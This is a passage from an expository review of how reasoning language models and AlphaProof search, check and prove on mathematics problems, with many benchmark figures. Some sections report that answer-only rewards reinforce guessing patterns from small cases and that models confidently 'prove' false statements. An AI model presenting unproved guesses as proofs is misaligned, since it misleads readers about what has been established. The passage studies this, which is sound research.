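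Shortening the chains did not solve this. Caldarella and colleagues stopped a model once its answer had stayed the same for two steps. This cut the average length from 17.2 lines to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% and the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 14.1%.

### Length and difficulty

Zhai and colleagues also sorted R1's attempts at MATH-500 by length into ten equal groups. Accuracy was 80.0% in the shortest group, peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth, and fell to 44.4% in the longest. This pattern seems to show that longer reasoning improves accuracy up to a point and then reduces it.

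Difficulty alone could cause most of the fall, since hard problems lead to attempts that are both long and wrong. The 8,192-token limit in Zhai and colleagues' experiment may also have cut off some of the longest attempts before they reached an answer.

Comparing attempts at the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, generated 20 attempts per question, discarded those that did not finish, and scored the longest, the shortest and one chosen at random. The table gives averages over three mathematics competitions of 30 questions each.

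| Model | Longest | Random | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 28.9% | 47.7% | 63.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37.8% | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.7% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 58.9% | 78.2% | 83.3% |

Difficulty therefore does not fully explain why accuracy falls in very long chains. Harder questions still needed longer chains on average, and the shortest attempt was not always the best. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with its shortest attempts and 72.3% with randomly chosen ones.

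Accuracy also rises with length at first when attempts at the same problem are compared. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) rescaled lengths within each AIME 2024 problem and found that accuracy rose, peaked and then fell as length increased, both for Qwen3 and for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. *To Think or Not to Think* made a similar adjustment and found that accuracy on partly solved questions, where length matters most, peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt. On easy questions, where overthinking is most noticeable, length had little effect on accuracy.

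Even within one question, a long attempt may be long because it has already gone wrong. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer chains on science questions came with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, as one would expect if models keep writing when they are stuck. Testing whether the extra length causes the errors requires changing the length and measuring accuracy again. Zhang and colleagues' early stop did raise Qwen3-235B's score on date arithmetic. But in *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the text after the first answer helped on balance across five mathematics tests. Stopping Qwen3-8B at the first answer it wrote saved 30% of tokens but lowered its average score from 84.7% to 80.9%.

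### What a second check is worth

A defender of long chains can argue that repetition is necessary for reliability, since people check their work too. A reasonable test of this is how often a check changes the answer. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 attempts from each of eight reasoning models, used a language model to find every point where an attempt stated an answer, and compared each answer with the one before.

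More than 90% of the re-checks confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Changes from right to wrong must also be uncommon, since less than 10% of re-checks changed the answer at all. This is another reason to treat Caldarella and colleagues' harmful rates as upper estimates, because many of the answers they count as lost were ones the model gave only when interrupted. The models also re-checked more on easier problems. DeepSeek-R1-0528 stated an answer 6.3 times per attempt on MATH-500 and 3.0 times on the harder AIME 2025.

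A low rate of corrections does not make checking worthless, because a model that is usually right has few errors to correct. The effect on final accuracy is more informative:

| Model and test | Accuracy of first answer | Accuracy of final answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, AIME 2024 | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% |

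R1-0528's errors fell from 24 in 500 to 8 on MATH-500 but hardly changed on AIME 2024. A plausible explanation is that checking corrects slips, which are a large share of the errors on easier problems, but seldom corrects a mistaken approach. Part of the gain on MATH-500 may, however, come from mistakes in extracting the answers. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the extracted answers to be correctly identified, and a misread first answer would look like an error that the model later fixed.

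Chen and colleagues' training experiment supports a small real benefit from re-checking. They trained QwQ-32B-Preview to prefer shortened versions of its own outputs. When those versions ended at the first correct solution, the model scored 91.0% on MATH-500 with 1,016 tokens on average. When they also included the next correct solution, it scored 92.8% with 1,331 tokens. The original model scored 93.0% with 2,408. Almost all the benefit therefore came from the first re-check, although that gain is only nine questions in 500.

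A number of checks that suits one model can be too few for another. On date arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after two successive verifications of the same answer, and its accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 68.9%. Allowing a third verification brought accuracy back to 80.2%, with about 40% less text than the full chain. The same two-verification rule raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B and halved the length of its output.

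Repeated checks add less reliability than their number suggests, because they are not independent. If two independent calculations each had a 10% chance of error, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But Chen and colleagues found that a model's second solution often repeats the method of the first, and so can repeat its mistake. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), a model gave an immediate answer and then one with full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the full reasoning often led to the same wrong answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wrong first step usually leads to a wrong final answer, and that models write about as much after a correct first step as after a wrong one. Starting a fresh attempt may therefore be a better check than continuing the old one. Hassid and colleagues ran several attempts in parallel and took the most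 common answer among the first three to finish. For the same number of tokens, this was more accurate than a vote among all the attempts.

Re-checks may be more useful as training material than as a way to correct answers. Kang and colleagues trained two conventional models on reasoning chains from stronger models, cut after either the first or the sixth statement of the answer, with the same total number of tokens in each training set. Training on the chains with more re-checking gave final accuracy about four points higher. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from corrections. In two other models, reinforcement learning similarly raised the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points and added at most 0.3 points through re-checking.

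### Models that set their own effort

These experiments all used open models from 2024 and 2025, most of which were not trained to match effort to difficulty. The nearest evidence on models with such training comes from Caldarella and colleagues' test of DualMind-VLM, a picture-reasoning model trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning. It wrote less than half as much as VL-Rethinker, a model trained to reflect (11.2 lines against 23.4), and was about as accurate (66.3% against 66.6%). It wrote about five unnecessary lines per problem, the fewest of the five models, and its harmful rate was 8.6%, against 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. Choosing when to reason thus removed much of the unnecessary writing but only some of the lost answers, although the two models also differ in other ways.

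The 60% to 90% redundancy figures should not be applied to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on these models without the raw chains of thought, though counting OpenAI's reasoning tokens on questions such as 2 + 3 would reveal gross waste. Researchers could repeat the measurements on DeepSeek's current models at each effort setting.

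## Trying case after case on hard problems

On easy problems, most re-checks confirm an answer the model already has, but on hard ones it may have no answer worth checking, so its chain of thought becomes a search. The model tries small values, guesses a pattern, splits the problem into cases, and drops an approach and returns to it later, as a mathematician might in rough notes. The kind of solution it produces depends on whether the search covers every possibility and whether the model finds an idea along the way.

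### A seating problem in twenty cycles

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* divides R1's chains of thought into cycles. The model restates the problem and works out a first answer, usually in its longest cycle. It then reconsiders some assumption in further cycles, often many of them, before settling on a final answer. GPT-4o labelled 400 chains this way, 100 of them on mathematics, and the researchers inspected the labels. In some later cycles, which they call *re-blooms*, the model breaks the problem down in a new way and follows it through. In *rumination* it returns to a breakdown it has already examined, and in *abandonment* it starts something new but doesn't finish it.

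One of the published chains answers a MATH-500 question about how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. Rotations count as the same seating. The table below follows the published excerpts, but its last column, which separates ideas from search, is an interpretation and was not in the original labels.

| Cycle | What the model does | Idea or search |
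|---|---|---|
| First | Treats the three friends as one block, which leaves six units to seat: 5! × 3! = 120 × 6 = 720 | Idea |
| 2 (re-bloom) | Fixes Pierre's seat to remove rotations, gets 2 × 5! = 240, and notices the conflict with 720 | Idea, with cases missing |
| 13 (rumination) | Considers fixing other people's seats and gets 240 again | Search |
| 18 (abandonment) | Starts guessing at a formula with (*n* − 1)! divided by *n*, then drops it | Search |
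| 20 (re-bloom) | Fixes Pierre again, puts Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, and gets 480 | Search, varying cycle 2 |

The correct answer is 720, which the model reached in its first cycle. Fixing Pierre's seat also gives this answer if every case is counted. Pierre can be on the left of the trio, in the middle or on the right. Each position leaves two ways to seat Rosa and Thomas and 5! ways to seat the others, so the total is 3 × 240 = 720. The 240 in cycle 2 is the count for a single position. The model needed only to list the three cases to resolve the conflict, but none of the published excerpts contains that list.

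On harder problems, R1 repeated more five-word sequences and used a less varied vocabulary. Longer texts tend to repeat more phrases, so length may explain part of the repetition.

### Habits that training strengthens

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied how such habits affect training. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After 250 steps of PPO training, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model of the same size, reached about 30%.

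Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked results, backtracked from failed approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones. With examples padded to the same length with placeholder tokens, Llama scored 30–35%, so the extra text alone did not produce the gain.

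When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened subgoals and working backwards. Late in its own training, Qwen stopped noting, for example, that 8 × 35 is too high, and just listed attempts until one hit the target. Here, the reward for correct answers clearly produced trial and error. But Countdown suits trial and error because it has a limited number of combinations and needs little mathematical knowledge, so the same might not happen with proofs.

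Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked for similar habits on a larger scale. They used GPT-4o to label 15,282 chains from 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six tests of reasoning and knowledge. The table shows how common three habits were and the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between text-only chains with and without each habit. The last column compares eight attempts by one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, at each of 250 MATH-500 problems.

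| Habit | Reasoning models | Comparison models | Accuracy difference, all questions | Accuracy difference, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considering alternatives or cases | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |

Reasoning models consider alternatives far more often, but this has little connection with whether their answers are right. Doubt was more common in wrong answers across all questions, but not among attempts at the same question, probably because hard questions cause both doubt and errors. The labels for considering alternatives are also fairly rough. Other models' labels agreed with GPT-4o's at 0.51 to 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

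The timing of backtracking matters as well as its frequency. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 chains by Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems. Wrong chains contained more revisions and more late bursts of backtracking than correct ones, even when compared at the same fraction of the way through. Eleven other model and test pairings showed the same pattern.

Some backtracking has little to do with the problem being solved. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of straight-line solutions from DeepSeek-V3 and backtracking ones from R1. Opening a chain with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently triggered backtracking. On arithmetic with altered rules, the models mostly reasoned in a straight line by default, even though making them backtrack raised performance by up to 60%.

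### Leaving a sound idea too early

A model can also try so many approaches that it finishes none of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this *underthinking* in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They used Llama-3.3-70B to split chains of thought wherever the reasoning model actually changed approach, often at a word such as "alternatively". On average, wrong responses contained 418% more changes of approach and 225% more tokens than correct ones. Part of that difference must come from difficulty, since harder problems lead to both more switching and more errors.

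In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview tried 25 approaches in 7,681 tokens. In the first, which took 411 tokens, it identified two equations as ellipses and set them equal. This could have led to the answer, but the model moved on to other approaches and ended with a guess.

Wang and colleagues then had two models judge whether each abandoned approach could have led to the right answer. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one approach that the judges accepted. This figure may be much too high. The judges saw the correct answer, and in a check on 90 final approaches they accepted about 18% of those that had ended in a wrong answer. If a chain had ten unsound approaches and the judges accepted each independently at that rate, they would accept at least one 87% of the time.

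Discouraging switches between approaches gives firmer evidence about whether switching too early lowers accuracy. For the first 600 tokens of each approach, Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively", which cut the odds of choosing them about twentyfold. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. R1's use of switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Premature switching therefore seems to have lowered the weaker model's accuracy somewhat and R1's very little.

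### Enumeration and sampling

Checking the six possible remainders on division by 6 proves by enumeration that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every whole number *n*, because every whole number has one of those remainders. Testing every *n* from 1 to 1,000 is only sampling, since infinitely many numbers remain untested. To enumerate, a solver needs a reason why the cases cover everything and a way to track which ones it has done.

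Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models do not search systematically. They define a systematic search as one that makes only permitted moves, reaches a solution and includes no unnecessary steps. A model can meet this definition by going straight to a solution and leaving most cases unexamined, so meeting it does not show that the model enumerates cases.

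One of their experiments does test enumeration, by asking six models to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. As the number of orderings grew, all six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, eventually found a smaller share of them, and the smaller models declined faster. Token limits may explain some of the decline. The three smallest models were limited to 32,768 tokens, and listing the 5,040 orderings of seven different items would take 35,280 tokens even at one token per item.

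Lu and colleagues also give a formula for how omissions add up. Suppose a solver has to make *d* choices in a row, *m* different sequences of choices lead to a solution, and at each choice the solver keeps the branch it needs with probability *q*. Its chance of finding at least one solution is

```
P = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m
```

If the solver misses a needed branch one time in 20, so that *q* = 0.95, the formula gives:

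| Choices in a row | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

A solver that skips branches can therefore look almost perfect on short problems with several solutions and fail on longer ones. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but skipping a branch loses every solution in it, so the right-hand column probably overstates the solver's chances.

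Repeating a case wastes effort but, unlike skipping one, leaves no gap. Lu and colleagues found many repeats in the 24 Game, where the player makes 24 from four numbers. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, Sonnet 3.7 tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 at least three times, getting 19 each time, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). On the same numbers, QwQ-32B cycled between two failed attempts until it ran out of tokens.

Loops like this also occur on competition problems. In *Free()*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) sampled 480 chains by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. Of the 31 that reached the length limit, 26 were stuck in loops. They then trained an add-on that periodically deletes parts of the chain that are no longer needed. Average accuracy on six hard tests rose from 44.2% to 48.1% with 21% fewer tokens, which suggests that old dead ends hinder the search.

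Models may also stop searching too soon. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which reasoning grew longer as problems became more complex, but beyond some point grew shorter, even though the models had tokens left. A solver that was enumerating cases would keep writing more as the number of cases grew. When experts graded university-level proofs for *QEDBENCH* (2026), leading models also did markedly worse in the areas of discrete mathematics that call for exhaustive search. A model that can run code can avoid much of this problem by writing a short program to list every case.

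### Right answers from unproved patterns

Trying a few small cases is often enough to get the answer. Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. The first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which suggests that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² and the answer is 10,000. That answer is correct, but checking these cases doesn't prove it.

A second problem is to find the greatest possible number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of *n* points on it. For one to five points the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Doubling predicts 512 regions for ten points, but the true number is 256, and the pattern already fails at six points, which give 31. The reasoning is the same in both problems, but a checker that compares final answers would give the first a reward of 1 and the second 0. If guessed patterns are usually right on the training problems, training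 will reinforce guessing.

The habit of trying cases becomes visible when a problem requires a proof. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports that on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, models frequently claimed that a pattern from small cases held in general without proving it. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found the same error in olympiad solutions by OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, R1 and other models, and called it "proof by example". Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded proofs by models, were instructed to fail any solution that relied on an unproven pattern.

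Assuming symmetry is a similar shortcut. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025), o3-mini solved an optimisation problem by assuming two sides of a figure were equal, without showing that this gave the best value. On a harder problem, a model that assumed symmetry answered 3,081 when the correct value was 2,625.

It is harder to find out how often a right answer rests on such a guess. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning. That study found a wider gap in larger models, but *Stress-Testing* found a smaller one in the best and largest models.

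Nyandwi and colleagues offer another partial measure. When GPT-4o found at least one failure in a reasoning model's chain on MATH-500, the final answer was still right 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the comparison models. In many of these cases, the model may have corrected itself. The list of failures also includes "lucky guess", which inflates the rate because it applies only when the answer is right. Neither figure isolates unproved patterns, so the evidence shows that they are common in failed proofs but not how many correct answers depend on them.

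Newer models still frequently "prove" false statements despite high scores in competitions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reached 97% on AIME and on HMMT, another competition with short answers, and that models also did well on difficult proof contests. But many models scored below 20% when tested on false statements.

### Hidden chains and human scratch work

Most of the labelled chains come from small or older open models. For stronger models, outsiders usually have only summaries or general descriptions of style. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, commissioned by the model's developer, xAI, describes Grok 4 as good at involved computations but still inclined to "low-level grinds".

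In a result from May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, quotes a passage from the model's chain of thought that contains a central idea. The model writes that the best arrangements can always be built from algebraic numbers, though perhaps very complicated ones. It then raises the possibility that this complexity could be a source of counterexamples, and writes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." (A number field is a system of numbers made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions.) This idea changes where the model searches instead of adding one more case. But OpenAI published only "an abridged version" of the chain, which Smithsonian Magazine calls a "rewritten summary", so readers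 can't tell how many other approaches the model tried before or after that passage.

Even a complete chain of thought may leave out part of the search. When Qwen stopped commenting on its Countdown attempts, Gandhi and colleagues inferred that it was still checking them without writing the checks down, but someone labelling the text would record less checking. Labels can be reasonably repeatable and still miss these unwritten checks. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), three language models and a keyword search sorted steps into reflection, backtracking and everything else. Each pair agreed on more than 85% of steps, but they could label only what the model had written.

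The comparison with people is weaker still. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* compares R1's reasoning cycles with the stages that psychologists and mathematicians describe in human problem solving. People may start with a quick answer based on a similar problem, which R1 rarely does. They also tend to plan before they act, while R1 does both at once. R1 also keeps reopening assumptions just after expressing confidence in them. However, the paper draws on general accounts of human problem solving, not notes from people working on the same problems. People seldom keep their failed attempts, and published proofs leave them out. Some of R1's resemblance to human reasoning may also be copied, since its training included examples that people had corrected.

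*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compares people and models at combining elements to discover new ones. R1 performed almost as well as people. It tried more new combinations that failed than people or o1 did, but not more that succeeded, which suggests that it explored less effectively. A similar comparison in mathematics would require people to record every attempt, including the bad ones, while solving the same problems as the models.

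## Formal proofs written by AlphaProof and later provers

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, wrote the first machine-made formal proofs to attract wide attention. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it solved three of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad, including the hardest, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, announced the proofs on the Lean community's forum, where other users found their style startling.

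### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof treats proving as a game against Lean. A position is the list of goals still to prove, a move is a tactic, and AlphaProof wins when no goals remain. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the position as input, proposes tactics and estimates how promising the position is. According to the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper, the search samples six tactics at a time. Lean runs each one and either rejects it or returns the new goals. The search then extends the branches that seem promising, while still exploring some it has seldom tried. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, taught itself chess and Go in much the same way.

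A tactic may split one goal into several, all of which need proofs. According to Rigby's *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a developer's blog post, the search values such a split by its hardest goal.

The network first trained on 300 billion tokens, then for 500 steps on 300,000 examples of tactics from mathlib. A Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. In the main training run, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the translated statements, and each proof that Lean accepted became training material. A tenth of the training examples in this run still came from mathlib.

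After each failed attempt at a problem, AlphaProof ran a larger search, from 250 simulations up to a limit of 16,000. Problems it had fully proved received a weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for problems classed as interesting. Training therefore rarely returned to solved problems, leaving AlphaProof little chance to replace an awkward proof with a tidier one.

AlphaProof can keep training while it attempts a hard problem. It works on automatically generated variants of the problem and uses the proofs it finds to update its network until it can solve the original. The table shows how many olympiad problems in a test set it solved with different amounts of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

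| Computing time per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Combinatorics lagged far behind. When a forum user suggested that it might suit a machine that can try every case, Wieser replied that simulating a game proves something only if it covers every strategy the opponent could use.

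In the blog post *AlphaProof and the IMO*, written before the paper appeared, lemmata guessed that correctness was the system's only objective. The search may also favour proofs with fewer tactics, because its settings include a "value discount" of 0.99. In reinforcement learning, a discount usually makes a success worth a little less for every step it takes to reach. At 0.99 per step, a success ten tactics away is worth 0.90 and one a hundred tactics away is worth 0.37. If AlphaProof's discount works this way, packing several small proofs into one tactic raises a proof's value, because the discount depends on the number of tactics and not on their length or clarity.

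### An induction on the number 12

Problem 2 of the 2024 olympiad is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* stops changing once *n* is large enough. The only such pair is *a* = *b* = 1.

The key is to look at remainders on division by *K* = *ab* + 1. This number has no factor in common with *a* or *b*, so by a theorem of Euler there is an exponent *m* for which *a*ᵐ and *b*ᵐ both leave remainder 1. The proof then has two steps:

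- Take a large *n* that is one less than a multiple of *m*. Multiplying *a*ⁿ + *b* by *a* gives *a*ⁿ⁺¹ + *ab*, which leaves the same remainder as 1 + *ab*, namely 0. So *K* divides *a*ⁿ + *b*, and by the same argument it divides *b*ⁿ + *a*. It therefore divides the final common divisor.
- Now take a large *n* that is a multiple of *m*. *K* still has to divide *a*ⁿ + *b*, which leaves the same remainder as 1 + *b*. So *ab* + 1 divides *b* + 1, which is possible only if *a* = 1. Exchanging the letters gives *b* = 1.

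For *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, *K* is 7. When *n* = 5, the two numbers are 35 and 245, which are both multiples of 7. When *n* = 6, they are 67 and 731, and neither is a multiple of 7.

AlphaProof found this idea. lemmata judges that its argument more or less matches the nicest of the official solutions. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, wrote in Wieser's thread that that official solution came from the marking scheme and was simpler than those on the committee's shortlist. The one conceptual oddity lemmata noticed is that AlphaProof first proves that *a* = *b* = 1 if *K* divides the common divisor, and only afterwards proves that *K* does divide it.

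For problems that required finding an answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, generated hundreds of candidate answers, so AlphaProof did not have to find the answer itself. A user quotes this explanation from the AlphaProof paper in the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025).

Most of this is hard to see in the Lean code. The code opens with an induction on the number 12, which it writes as `(10)+2`. An induction normally proves a statement for 0 and then shows that if the statement holds for one number, it holds for the next. Here the statement does not mention 12, so the base case is the whole problem, and the second part only requires showing that the statement follows from itself. AlphaProof proved the full statement in the base case and finished the second part with the tactic `congr 26`, where a person would write `assumption`.

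The mathematician Floris van Doorn, who pointed this out in Wieser's thread, called the proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". He had read only the first few lines of each, and was just as amazed that a system taking such steps had reached a solution. He also found `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))`, which means the same as `u (-a)`. He thought a contestant who began with this induction would probably still get full marks, because olympiad graders tolerate odd remarks alongside a correct argument.

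Kevin Lacker, another user, compared the useless steps to the apparently random moves that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played when it was already winning. It played them because a win by one point counted as much as a win by twenty. The known details of the search fit this comparison. The induction adds a single tactic and an extra goal that one more tactic closes. If the search values a split by its hardest part, the easy extra goal doesn't change the value, and a discount of 0.99 lowers it by only 1% for the wasted tactic. Even a preference for fewer tactics may therefore be too weak to remove such steps.

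Myers suggested another explanation. Language models sometimes do better when they can write filler before an answer, so AlphaProof might have learned to insert harmless steps before difficult ones. Nobody in the thread had the data to test this.

Kim Morrison thought the syntax looked more like "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than like the work of a model that had read human proofs. The training settings partly support this. The training stage devoted to mathlib lasted only 500 steps, compared with a million steps of reinforcement learning. But mathlib examples stayed in the mixture throughout, and the odd syntax developed anyway. Morrison worried that future AI systems and mathematicians might not understand each other, but argued that an incomprehensible prover would still be useful, because a researcher who has guessed an intermediate result often mainly needs to know whether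 it is true.

The published versions of the 2024 proofs are easier to follow than AlphaProof's own output because Lean experts added explanatory comments. According to Wieser, the paper prints the same proofs without the comments.

### Familiar ideas in unfamiliar code

The supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper contains several more proofs. The shortest solves Problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad, in which *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 and *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1. The task is to show that

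```
(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1
```

AlphaProof's proof has two tactics. With most of the arguments left out, they are:

```
have' := Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted …
nlinarith [this …, pow_three (a-b), pow_three (b-c), …]
```

The first cites the weighted inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, a standard olympiad tool that is in mathlib. With *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* as both the numbers and their weights, the inequality gives *a*ᵃ*b*ᵇ*c*ᶜ*d*ᵈ ≤ *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². A person would normally start the same way.

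The remaining step is to prove that (*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*)(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²) is less than 1. On paper, one can write 1 as (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)³, expand it and drop the products of three different letters, which are positive. The remaining terms that contain *a*² add up to *a*²(*a* + 3*b* + 3*c* + 3*d*), which is at least *a*²(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) because *b* ≥ *d*. Similar bounds for the terms with *b*², *c*² and *d*² also follow from the ordering of the letters.

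AlphaProof leaves all of this to `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies known facts together and looks for a combination that yields the inequality. AlphaProof supplies some cubes as hints. The proof is very short and rests on the usual idea, but a reader learns only that a suitable combination exists, not where the ordering of the variables matters.

The idea is harder to recognise in the proof of Putnam 2002 A2, a problem from an American university competition. The problem is to show that, given any five points on a sphere, at least four lie in one hemisphere, including its edge. The usual proof draws a great circle through two of the points. One of the two resulting hemispheres must contain at least two of the other three points, along with the two on the circle.

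AlphaProof first proves that an all-zero matrix has determinant zero, which the rest of the argument does not seem to need. It then forms a matrix from the first point, the negative of the second, and a row of zeros. The row of zeros makes the determinant zero, so some nonzero vector *v* is perpendicular to both points. The plane perpendicular to *v* cuts the sphere in a great circle through the two points, as in the usual proof. The code uses the zero determinant long before proving it, the same reversed order as in the 2024 problem. Lacker guessed that AlphaProof leaves steps in the order the search found them, where a person would rearrange them.

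The proof checks which side of the circle each of the other three points is on. In the table, + means the side towards *v* (including the circle) and − means the other side.

| Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Points in one hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | either | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| + | − | + | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| + | − | − | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| − | + | + | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| − | + | − | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| − | − | either | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

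A human proof replaces the table with the observation that two of any three points must be on the same side. The same argument works for seven points, where at least three of the remaining five are on the same side, so some hemisphere contains five. Casework would need a new, much longer table. AlphaProof's proof thus combines the human idea with a small exhaustive check.

Because these proofs rely so heavily on automated tactics, they can break when the tactics change. In November 2025, a user in Wieser's later thread pasted another of the supplement's proofs into Lean and got an error, because the tactic `field_simp` had changed since AlphaProof used it. The proof still works in the older version of Lean.

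### Cases without a general result

Problem 6 was the hardest of the 2024 olympiad, and only five contestants solved it. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives the statement. A function *f* from the rational numbers to the rational numbers is *aquaesulian* if, for every *x* and *y*, at least one of these equations holds:

```
f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y      or      f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)
```

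The task is to find the largest number of different values that *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take for any one such function. The answer is 2.

The "or" makes the problem hard, because either equation may hold for any given pair. Human solutions deal with this by proving general facts about *f*, such as that it never takes the same value twice. Putting *y* = *x* makes the two equations identical, so *f*(*x* + *f*(*x*)) = *x* + *f*(*x*) for every *x*. Now suppose *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) are both *k*. Then *f*(*x* + *k*) = *x* + *k* and *f*(*y* + *k*) = *y* + *k*. Whichever original equation holds for *x* and *y* gives *x* + *k* = *y* + *k*, so *x* = *y*. This short argument covers both cases at once, so later steps can use the result for any pair of numbers.

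lemmata found nothing general about *f* in AlphaProof's proof. It applies the defining condition over and over to particular values, which produces a long series of cases, and settles them all. Tidier code would not help much here, because the argument itself consists of cases. lemmata concludes that a mathematician could trust the result but would learn little about why it is true.

The proof also has to show that two values are possible, which requires finding an example. One function that works is *f*(*x*) = 2⌊*x*⌋ − *x*, where ⌊*x*⌋ is *x* rounded down. The sum *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) is 0 when *r* is a whole number and −2 otherwise. Timothy Gowers, who marked the solutions with Myers, told Google DeepMind that it was "very impressive" for the program to find "a non-obvious construction". The announcement does not name the problem he meant.

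AlphaProof used the same method and training for the two harder problems it solved in 2024, but its proof of one follows an elegant human solution, while its proof of the other works through cases.

### Longer proofs with more structure

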